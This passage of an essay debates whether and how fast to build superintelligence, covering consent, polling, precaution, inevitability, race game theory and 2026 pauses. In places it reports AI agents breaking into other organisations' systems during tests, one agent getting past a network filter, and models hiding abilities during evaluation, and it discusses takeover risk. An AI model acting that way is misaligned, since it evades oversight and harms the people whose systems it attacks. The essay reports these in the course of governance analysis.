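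Nobody consented to the status quo either, including growing old. A majority that refused superintelligence would be deciding for those who wanted to take the chance. Refusing may also impose deaths, if superintelligence would have saved people now dying of disease and old age.

The strength of this objection depends on what the refusal takes away. A patient who dies because nobody has found a cure is unlucky, but nobody has wronged her. If a government confiscated a finished cure, she would have a serious complaint. A ban on superintelligence falls in between, because willing developers exist but the cure does not. It also differs from a ban on an experimental drug, because a dying patient who tries the drug risks only her own life, while the launch of a superintelligence could not be limited to volunteers.

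The objection still exposes a gap in Häggström's proposal. Suppose 40% of the world wanted to launch, 35% were opposed and 25% had no opinion. Developers could not launch if launching required a solid majority, but they could if banning required one. The consent argument therefore needs a further reason for making restraint the default. One reason is that people who wait can still launch later, whereas a launch cannot be undone. This carries little weight for an 80-year-old, who may die before a later launch.

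### The old, the sick and the poor

Bostrom uses this point to show that the best time to launch is different for different groups. Suppose that waiting ten years would cut the risk that a launch kills everyone from 20% to 5%, and that a successful launch would bring the new medicine immediately. Launching now gives everybody an 80% chance of getting it. A 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 99% chance of living through the wait, so waiting raises her chance of getting the medicine to 94%. An 80-year-old has only about a 40% chance of living that long, so waiting lowers his to 38%.

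Sick people are in the same position as the 80-year-old. Poor people have more reason to gamble than rich people, as in Jones's models, and they also tend to die sooner. Bostrom notes that poor countries have younger populations, but says this narrows the gap in remaining years between rich and poor countries without closing it. On a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, these facts are a reason to launch earlier than the unweighted sum would imply.

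The age argument reverses under what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. On this view, the young have the most to lose from an early launch and the old have little to gain. Bostrom rejects the view because extra years now come with illness and loneliness, which the new medicine might remove. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, so they evidently still valued living longer.

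Who would benefit is a different question from who should decide. An 85-year-old may accept a 20% risk for herself, but her need gives her no right to accept it for her granddaughter. Weighting votes would not help much. If votes counted in proportion to the years each voter could lose, a 20-year-old with 60 years ahead would have nearly seven times the say of an 80-year-old with nine. Weighting by urgency would instead favor the 80-year-old. Equal votes are crude, but neither age group has a better claim than the other to set the weights.

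Most older Americans do not seem to share the impatience for AI that Bostrom expects of them. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 60% of Americans aged 60 or over hold that view, compared with 70% of those under 30. The gap is in the direction Bostrom's argument predicts, but worries about jobs could also explain it, and the question did not mention superintelligence or longer lives. Bostrom warns that stated preferences may not match self-interest. Some people doubt that AI would bring the benefits, and others misjudge what is good for them. A grandmother may also want a slower pace for her grandchild's sake, without misunderstanding anything, and a fair procedure would count her refusal like any other.

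### A share for everyone at risk

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that if a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence would bear her share of the risk from superintelligence, fairness requires that she get a commensurate share of the benefits. They generalise this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers should consider having people who endanger others compensate them for the risk itself, especially when compensation for the harm would be impossible, for example because the victims would be dead.

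Compensating people in advance would be enormously expensive. US regulators value a prevented death at about $13 million, a figure economists derive from what people demand for accepting small extra risks. At that rate, compensation for a 1% chance of death would be about $130,000 per American, or about $44 trillion for all 340 million, more than the country produces in a year. The true figure may be higher, because people usually demand more per unit of risk as risks grow. No developer could pay this, so in practice compensation would have to be a claim on the benefits if all went well.

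Honouring such a claim might cost little. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of output would give everyone $40,000 a year. Nobody yet knows who would control that wealth, so people who dislike risk have reason to agree now to share it. Once somebody has the wealth, an unenforceable promise to share it may be worth very little to the girl in Azerbaijan.

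Bostrom and colleagues caution that a government may discourage useful experiments if it makes innovators pay for the risks they impose but does not reward the wider benefits they often create and cannot charge for.

Sharing the gains from advanced AI does not replace consent. A man who bets your house without asking has wronged you even if he wins and gives you half. But an offer to share the gains would answer the objection that only the companies would profit, and it might persuade some objectors to agree.

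### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By late July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

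The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The statement does use the word "prohibition", but Russell is right that it works like drug approval, under which a product stays off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe.

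Requiring public support guards against experts imposing a technology that the public does not want, and requiring scientific consensus guards against a hopeful majority gambling with everyone else's lives. But the signatories do not say who would judge whether either condition holds, or which country's public counts. The definition of superintelligence also varies. The preamble describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while Hardin defines superintelligence as outperforming all humans at most of them. Developers might reach the second standard well before the first.

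Accelerationists have a more basic objection to the first condition. If Bostrom is right that safety research advances fastest once researchers have a powerful system to study, a ban on development could prevent the work that would produce the consensus that the condition requires. Supporters of the ban can reply that researchers can learn a good deal from weaker systems. If they are wrong, the temporary ban would become permanent.

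### What Americans tell pollsters

The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) presents a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. About 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from the second figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes too far, because people who reject fast, unregulated development may still want the technology. In a fuller analysis of the same survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that AI companies had never asked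 humanity whether this was acceptable, and added, "We did", although the survey covered only 2,000 Americans.

In the latest poll of American adults, conducted by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). "Too fast" was the answer of 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Eight in ten of all respondents thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

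A September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, finds that most prefer measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or leaving companies alone. Yet 69% of 1,004 likely voters favoured a conditional ban on superintelligence in a March web survey published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). These answers are consistent, since someone can want today's AI to continue more slowly and superintelligence to wait for proof.

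Campaigners commissioned some of these surveys, and the wording of the questions affects the results. In 2023 the polling company YouGov found that between 58% and 61% of Americans supported a pause on some AI research. One version of its question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, told respondents only that "some" leaders had signed and that others disagreed, 51% supported a pause.

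These are opinions about pace and safety, and they fall well short of the informed consent Häggström wants. To find out whether people would accept Bostrom's bargain, pollsters would have to ask them about it directly, giving a specific chance that everyone dies and a specific gain in years of life. They would also have to ask people outside the United States, who make up about 96% of humanity.

### The precautionary principle

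The side with the burden of proof loses if it cannot make its case. The burden matters most when evidence is poor. Suppose everyone agrees that a 1% risk of catastrophe is the most we should accept, and the evidence is compatible with anything from 0.1% to 20%. Developers would not be allowed to build if they had to show that the risk is below 1%, but they would be allowed to build if their critics had to show that it is above 1%.

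Governments adopted a mild form of the precautionary principle at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. They agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. This permits early action but doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof. Scientists and activists drew up a stronger form at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998, which puts the burden on whoever proposes the activity. Häggström takes the same position on AI. He thinks the present risk is well into double-digit percentages, but says the burden is on developers to show that it is small, not on others to show that it is large.

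He also thinks developers currently have no way to do so. Their tests cannot cover every situation a model will meet, a clever model may hide its abilities during tests, and testing a dangerous model is itself dangerous. Counting failures will not work either. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time, engineers need about 300 trials in a row without a failure, and nobody can launch superintelligence 300 times. Developers would have to base their case on an understanding of how the system works, as engineers base the case for an untried bridge design on the physics of steel. Researchers do not yet understand AI models that well.

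Häggström cites the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, as a precedent for going ahead anyway. Physicists had asked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but a report by three of them called further work "highly desirable". Häggström finds a similar caveat in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, a model the company still released. The parallel is a little loose, because the physicists' report dates from 1946, after one test and two bombings had left the atmosphere intact. But nobody asked the rest of the world whether the calculations physicists did before the test were good enough.

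The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong principle forbids every option, including inaction, because there are risks on every side. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects some patients from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it treats. Similarly, building superintelligence might end humanity, but without it people might have no defence against some future pandemic. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks, often the new ones, and overlook the rest.

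The objection defeats a rule that applies to every risk, but Sunstein accepts a narrower one. When some outcomes would be catastrophic and nobody can estimate the probabilities, he thinks it can make sense to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, adds that this is reasonable only if people care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. Accelerationists and prohibitionists disagree about whether people should care about those gains. Someone content with an ordinary lifespan and slower progress gives up little by forgoing superintelligence, but the safe option guarantees almost nothing to someone dying at 50. The narrower rule therefore supports prohibitionists only if the worst case without superintelligence is clearly better than the worst case with it.

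### Radiation and the duty to justify

Most safety regulators never ask whether a product is worth having. The aviation authority that Amodei uses as his model checks that an aircraft is safe and leaves airlines to decide whether they need it. In a few fields, the law also requires someone to show that the product has a benefit.

Radiation regulators cannot wait for a use that is perfectly safe, because they assume that any dose of ionising radiation, however small, carries some risk of cancer. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most governments follow, instead recommends a justification principle, under which any decision that changes people's exposure should do more good than harm. Even then, operators must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable and, outside medical treatment, within fixed limits.

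European Union law requires governments to justify new types of practice involving ionising radiation before anyone adopts them. In Britain, which kept the rule after leaving the EU, a company or trade body applies and a minister weighs the economic and social benefits against the harm to health. In 2010 the energy secretary, Chris Huhne, found two nuclear reactor designs justified because he judged that the benefits of secure, low-carbon electricity outweighed a small health risk. The decision covered every reactor of those designs. Older practices did not need an application, although ministers can review them if important new evidence appears.

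The principle has mostly blocked minor products that offered little benefit or had an easy substitute, while allowing nuclear power. EU law forbids adding radioactive substances to toys, jewellery and cosmetics, such as the radium face cream that French shops sold in the 1930s. Many countries also stopped the sale of radioactive lightning conductors, which worked no better than ordinary ones. In 2011 the EU reasoned in a similar way about airport body scanners and approved only those that use no ionising radiation.

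The hard part of applying this to general-purpose AI is deciding what to justify. The commission separates three levels in medicine. It accepts that medical radiation does more good than harm overall, expects professional bodies to justify each procedure, such as a chest X-ray for suspected pneumonia, and leaves the doctor to justify the procedure for each patient. AI regulators could likewise ask for separate justifications for using a model to read scans and using it to trade shares. But an X-ray machine is harmless when switched off, whereas AI models have broken into other organisations' systems during tests, before anyone had approved a use. For catastrophic risks, regulators would have to judge the model itself, probably before training, when developers know least about what it will do.

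### Norway's test of social benefit

Under Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993, no one may release a genetically modified organism until the authorities are satisfied that it does not threaten health or the environment. The authorities must also give considerable weight to whether the release would benefit society and promote sustainable development. An advisory board on biotechnology examines these questions and the ethics of the case, and the government decides. A company can therefore show that its crop is safe and still be refused approval.

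By the early 2020s the Norwegian government had allowed the sale of a few varieties of cut carnation genetically modified to have unusual colours, but no genetically modified food. The carnations do little for society, so the authorities have apparently asked for less benefit where the risk is negligible. The board has advised against importing crops that tolerate glufosinate, a weedkiller that Norway largely forbids on its own fields. It reasoned that Norwegians should not benefit from a practice abroad that they consider too dangerous at home. It is hard to say how much the law has blocked, because companies that expect to be refused do not apply.

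A test like Norway's would require AI developers to say whom a system is for and how it would benefit society, which the aim of building AGI leaves open. But early chatbots would have had trouble passing it. In 2022 OpenAI could not have shown that ChatGPT would benefit society, and economists could estimate what users gained only after millions of people had used it. Regulators could allow a limited release and decide based on the evidence it produces, which is sensible for products they can withdraw.

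In 2018 the Norwegian board proposed softening its own regime. Developers would only have to notify the authorities of genetic changes that could arise naturally, while changes that cross the species barrier would get the full assessment. An AI regulator could similarly exempt most narrow systems, require notice of general models no more capable than those already in use, and require developers to make a positive case for anything more capable. Superintelligence would face the full test, because a limited release offers little protection if the system could escape it.

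Such a law would also work less well for superintelligence than for crops, because Norway can keep a seed out of its fields but could not keep out the effects of a superintelligence that another country had approved.

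## Will it be built anyway? Inevitability and the race

A refusal like Norway's would achieve little if some other country were certain to build superintelligence anyway. People who raise this worry often confuse inevitability (someone will build it whatever anyone decides) with competitive necessity (we must build it because a rival otherwise will). If two countries were each racing only because the other was, competitive necessity would hold for both, but superintelligence would not be inevitable, because an agreement between them could stop both.

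Neither claim shows that advanced AI is worth having. Another influenza pandemic is almost inevitable, but nobody thinks governments should start one. Governments try to delay it and use the time to prepare vaccines. If advanced AI were inevitable, trying to prevent it forever would be pointless, but people could still influence when it arrives and how its developers build it.

Inevitability would also change the baseline for judging a company's decision to build. If another company would build the same system a year later, the company that builds it now is responsible only for the effects of its arriving a year earlier, and for whatever it does better or worse than the other would have. This reduces both its blame for lost jobs and its credit for cures, so an executive who calls the job losses unavoidable can't consistently claim full credit for the cures.

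A claim that advanced AI is inevitable also needs a time frame. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) points out that almost anything will happen over a long enough period, including human extinction. He suggests specifying a number of years, which makes the claim testable. Even if machines will outthink people within a million years, that is no reason to build them now.

### The case from simultaneous invention

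Mechanize, the company Matthew Barnett co-founded, wants to automate the whole economy. In an essay for the company, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that people have little choice about it:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, and someone usually invents it soon after those are in place.
2. When a technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage, attempts to prevent it fail.
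3. AI that does whole jobs by itself would give such an advantage over AI that only assists workers.
4. So someone will build it, and the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others.

They support the first premise with inventions that several people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that now produces the world's aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and that single ones needed explaining. Separate civilisations also developed similar technology and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids and a tax bureaucracy, although their ancestors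 had lived apart from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and his colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor matters much. If Bell had given up, people would still have had telephones. But no government was trying to stop the telephone, so the example can't show what happens when governments do try. Lists of simultaneous inventions also include only technologies that somebody invented, so they omit any that everybody left alone.

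Whether an invention is inevitable also depends on how many people are attempting it. If 100 inventors each have an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. With only two inventors, it is under 10%. Frontier AI companies surely have a much better chance than 5% each, but there are few of them. Borretti counts only two that push the frontier, both in the same city and spending enormous sums, and he asks how anything so centralised can be inevitable. A single law could cover both companies, whereas no law could have reached every inventor who understood electricity.

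### Technologies that people slowed or stopped

Barnett and his colleagues expect readers to object that countries did restrain nuclear power and human cloning. They reply that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. They say the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to limit their spread. They also cite Britain's nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers evaded, and the American attempt in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption, which collapsed within five years. They accept that cloning is a real counterexample so far, but say that it has been feasible for only about one generation and gives nobody a quick advantage, because a clone takes decades to grow up.

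Their explanation of cloning is plausible. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, yet nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. Many countries forbid human cloning, few people want it, and those who want children have other ways to have them. Companies already earn money from AI, and governments expect it to win wars, so a ban on advanced AI would face far more pressure than the bans on cloning do.

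Nuclear weapons are a weaker example for Mechanize than they first appear. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Sweden and Switzerland considered building them and gave up the idea, and South Africa built six and dismantled them. Treaties, inspections and pressure from allies kept most capable countries from building weapons that would have made them more powerful.

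That partial success may not be enough for prohibitionists, however. The world has so far survived nine nuclear powers, but if a superintelligence could escape control, even one builder would be too many, so a treaty that worked as well as the one on nuclear weapons would still fail.

| Technology | Quick advantage to its users? | Good substitute? | Can outsiders detect the work? | Outcome so far |
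|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | No | Yes | With difficulty | No confirmed birth |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Yes | Yes | Slowed in some countries |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Usually | Nine countries have them |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Yes | With difficulty | Banned in 1972, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Strong encryption | Yes | No | No | Controls collapsed |
| Superintelligence | Probably | Disputed | While training needs many chips | Nobody has built it |

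Superintelligence is closer to weapons and encryption than to cloning in the size of the advantage it would give. It is closer to nuclear weapons in how easily its development can be detected, because training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, as a bomb takes uranium or plutonium. But once a company has trained a model, anyone who steals the file can copy it as easily as encryption software. Controls therefore have to work before or during training. They also need a way to check compliance, since the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after signing the treaty banning such weapons.

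Checking would get harder over time as training became cheaper. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year. A system that costs $10 billion to train today would cost about $10 million in ten years, and hundreds of organisations could afford that. Mechanize's claim might then hold over 50 years but not over ten. Barnett and his colleagues concede that governments can delay a technology or regulate its use.

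Borretti also answers the argument from economic advantage by saying that rich countries already forgo valuable things for safety's sake. His example is nuclear power, which he calls "effectively illegal everywhere". That is an exaggeration, since France gets most of its electricity from it. He adds that humans would lose control of a superintelligent economy and so would not benefit from its growth. If he is right, building superintelligence would be a mistake, but people could still build it unless governments and investors believed him.

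### Who gains from calling it inevitable

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema, O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that people in the industry manufacture the inevitability of AGI. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he thinks they mean that nobody can stop them. In his account, investors fund AGI because it seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments put off regulation to protect their national champions, while other kinds of AI are left short of funding. He adds that since the middle of the last century, forecasters have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, which is soon enough to justify investment but lets them postpone accountability.

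The executives could be right despite their interests. O'Sullivan's account of how the forecast works is a stronger objection. If AGI arrives partly because investors and governments believed that it would, they could have prevented it by acting differently. His point about slipping dates is weaker now that AI has improved. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by working with the company's model Claude, a claim that Common Dreams described as still unverified.

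That announcement prompted Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, to publish a post on 22 November. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he criticised a "lazy" way of thinking in the industry, which holds that superintelligence is inevitable and the only question is how to develop it safely. He argued that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI and that avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to change course. In a follow-up post, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that "this path is not inevitable".

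Wang's position is narrower than it sounds. His original post said that superintelligence "is arriving", and he seems to think that people can choose only what kind they get and who stays in charge. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, objected that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate a deal with China. Wang did mention that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that Mark Zuckerberg had asked all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to develop AI that improves itself.

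Even a firm believer in inevitability could accept part of what Wang says. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, argues that people can influence which technologies come first. Even if powerful hacking systems are certain to arrive, it matters whether software that repairs security holes arrives before them. The Mechanize essay ends by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", but if its premises are right, those engineers can change little except the date. Barnett and his colleagues therefore need a separate argument that sooner is better, and they say that automation would bring abundance and cures for billions of people now alive. As in Bostrom's models, the strength of that argument depends on the risk of catastrophe and on how much waiting would reduce it.

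### The race as a game

On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause". If China pulled ahead on AI, he said, "then nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Bessent was arguing from competitive necessity, and game theory can show when that argument works.

Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. A gets a payoff of 60 if neither races, 100 if it races alone and dominates, and 20 if only B races. If both race, each has an even chance of 100 or 20, minus 10 for the drawbacks of racing, for an expected payoff of 50. A is then better off racing whatever B does, because 100 beats 60 and 50 beats 20. The same is true for B, so both race and get 50 when they could have had 60. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma,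 with racing as the dominant strategy.

The table shows A's average payoff after adding a chance that any race ends in a catastrophe that hits both countries equally and has a payoff of −500.

| What happens | No risk | 5% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only A races | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Both race | 50 | 22.5 | −5 |
| Only B races | 20 | −6 | −32 |

At a 5% risk, racing is still dominant. At 10%, A should hold back if B does, for a payoff of 60 rather than 40, and should race only if B races, for −5 rather than −32. The switch comes at 6.7%, where racing alone is also worth 60. Above that, neither country has a reason to start a race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other.

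If joining the race makes the catastrophe more likely, A may be better off staying out even when B is already racing. When B racing alone creates a 10% risk, A gains by joining only if the risk then stays below about 15%, and two racers who both cut corners could easily push it higher.

The risk at which racing alone stops being better than mutual restraint depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If a catastrophe were only a little worse than defeat, with a payoff of 0 instead of −500, racing alone would be better up to a risk of 40%. Much of the disagreement between Bessent and those who want a pause may be about how much worse catastrophe is than defeat. A government that considers foreign domination nearly as bad as extinction will accept a great deal of risk to avoid it.

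Fear of defeat also matters when A is unsure what B will do. At a 10% risk, racing leaves A 27 points better off if B races and 20 points worse off if B holds back, so A should race if it thinks B is more than 43% likely to do so. If A's leaders fear defeat enough to rate it −400, that threshold falls to about 9%. Both sides might prefer restraint and still race out of mistrust. In this situation, known as a stag hunt, good evidence that the other side is holding back could be enough to prevent a race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a treaty needs penalties because each side wants to cheat.

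### The arguments for racing, and the replies

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that the best-known advocates of an American race to AGI share four assumptions. These advocates think that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its sole controller a decisive strategic advantage (a lead big enough to dominate the world), that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing or will. They can also argue that aligned AGI would bring great benefits sooner, that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, and that AI which improves AI could turn a small lead into a huge one.

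Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept most of this at first, and argue that racing is a bad bet even for the winner. They list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe:

- a misaligned AGI takes over;
- whoever controls an obedient AGI uses it to dominate everyone else;
- a rival about to lose the race starts a preventive war;
- many smaller disruptions add up to a collapse;
- competition leads people to hand over power to AI little by little.

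Solving alignment, the problem of making AI act as its developers intend, removes only the first of the five risks. If each had an independent 3% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be 14%, and solving alignment would reduce it only to 11.5%. Addressing some of the others requires treaties or new laws, which legislators and diplomats can't produce faster just because the models have improved.

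They also argue that racing hurts safety research rather than helping it. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. And much safety research consists of tests that show when a system is too dangerous, which are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping. A supporter of Bostrom's "swift to harbor" plan could agree, since that plan requires a pause at the end, which a country in a close race may not dare to take.

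They also question how much the winner would gain. It might need a large lead to dominate its rival, and such a lead is hard to keep. AI companies can't yet stop well-funded states from stealing their models, and a rival facing defeat could sabotage or bomb a data centre. If AI improved itself so quickly that the leader pulled far ahead anyway, the leader would also be more likely to lose control of it, in which case nobody would win.

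Their game matrices support their argument less than they suggest. They start from a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 if neither side races, 4 for racing alone, 2 if both race and 0 for being left behind. The extra risks lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, but racing is still dominant. Doubts about the prize lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, but it is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other side races. They get a stag hunt only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, to reflect the benefits of cooperation. They could have got a stag hunt without this last step by also counting the risk of catastrophe against a country that races alone, since it too would be rushing.

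In 2025 they also doubted that a race had begun. They pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They cited work that found no good evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, and warned that an American race could start the Chinese one that Americans fear. The American side has since changed. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered calls to slow down in September 2026 by saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

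### Should the careful developer lead?

Companies make a similar argument about one another. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He wants a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals copy its safety practices. O'Sullivan replies that "speed becomes safety" because every company can point to someone less careful, such as a Chinese laboratory or a rival that gives its models away.

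Suppose, for illustration, that a careless company's superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careful company's would have a 5% chance, and the first one built settles the matter. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it enters and has a 60% chance of winning, the risk falls to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%. But if its entry makes everyone hurry, adding ten percentage points to each company's risk, the total is 21%, and it should have stayed out. The first system also may not settle the matter, because the careless company could still build its own later.

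The blogger thezvi also objects to the hurry in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He says Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can race to the top, and that this draws others into both races. Amodei's best evidence that Anthropic is a good influence comes from recruitment. When new employees told the companies they had turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies became much more interested in the practice. thezvi finds this encouraging, but notes that a company in second place can have the same influence.

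Critics also doubt that a company leading the race can judge its own case fairly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He wants regulation to change what companies can profit from. Häggström complained earlier in 2026 that Amodei treated pushing ahead with capabilities as the only option. By September Amodei was calling for slower progress, although he still wanted Anthropic to build.

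Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards shows how competition can weaken caution. In February 2026 the company rewrote its policy, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes sense if the careful developer should lead, because a company that pauses while others are level with it gives up its influence. But the pledge now lapses when the race is closest, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. If every company reserved the same exception, none of them would pause. A promise to stop whenever competitors verifiably stop would protect Anthropic's position equally well and give the others a reason to join.

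A government can also stop a race among its own companies with a law that binds them all, an option rival countries lack. "If we stop, our competitor won't" is a reason for such a law. An American company can't use it to object to American regulation that also covers its competitors, although it can still argue that China won't stop.

### Pauses and calls for pacing in 2026

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described a consensus among AI developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone. Within weeks, two companies stopped some of their work on their own. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said on 31 August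 that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another agent got past a network filter on 20 September, OpenAI announced a wider pause on training and using its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI also shelved a planned release. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

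These pauses disprove the claim that a company can never stop alone, but most were short, and each company had its own reasons to stop. A company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and investigations, so carrying on would harm the company too. It has much less reason to stop for a year to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

Governments have also forced delays. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities similar to those of the suspended models. Officials can therefore hold up a finished model within weeks, at least at companies under their jurisdiction.

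On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200. They want the ability to slow down but leave open whether anyone should use it, and the letter does not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

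Amodei went further on 12 September and said that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had two reasons, the growing use of AI to build its successors and the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he expected that within six to 12 months misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He proposed three steps:

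1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic adopted the first step on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about loss of control, since the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. Evaluators inside a company can see whether it keeps its promises, but they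 slow it down only if it has promised to go slower.

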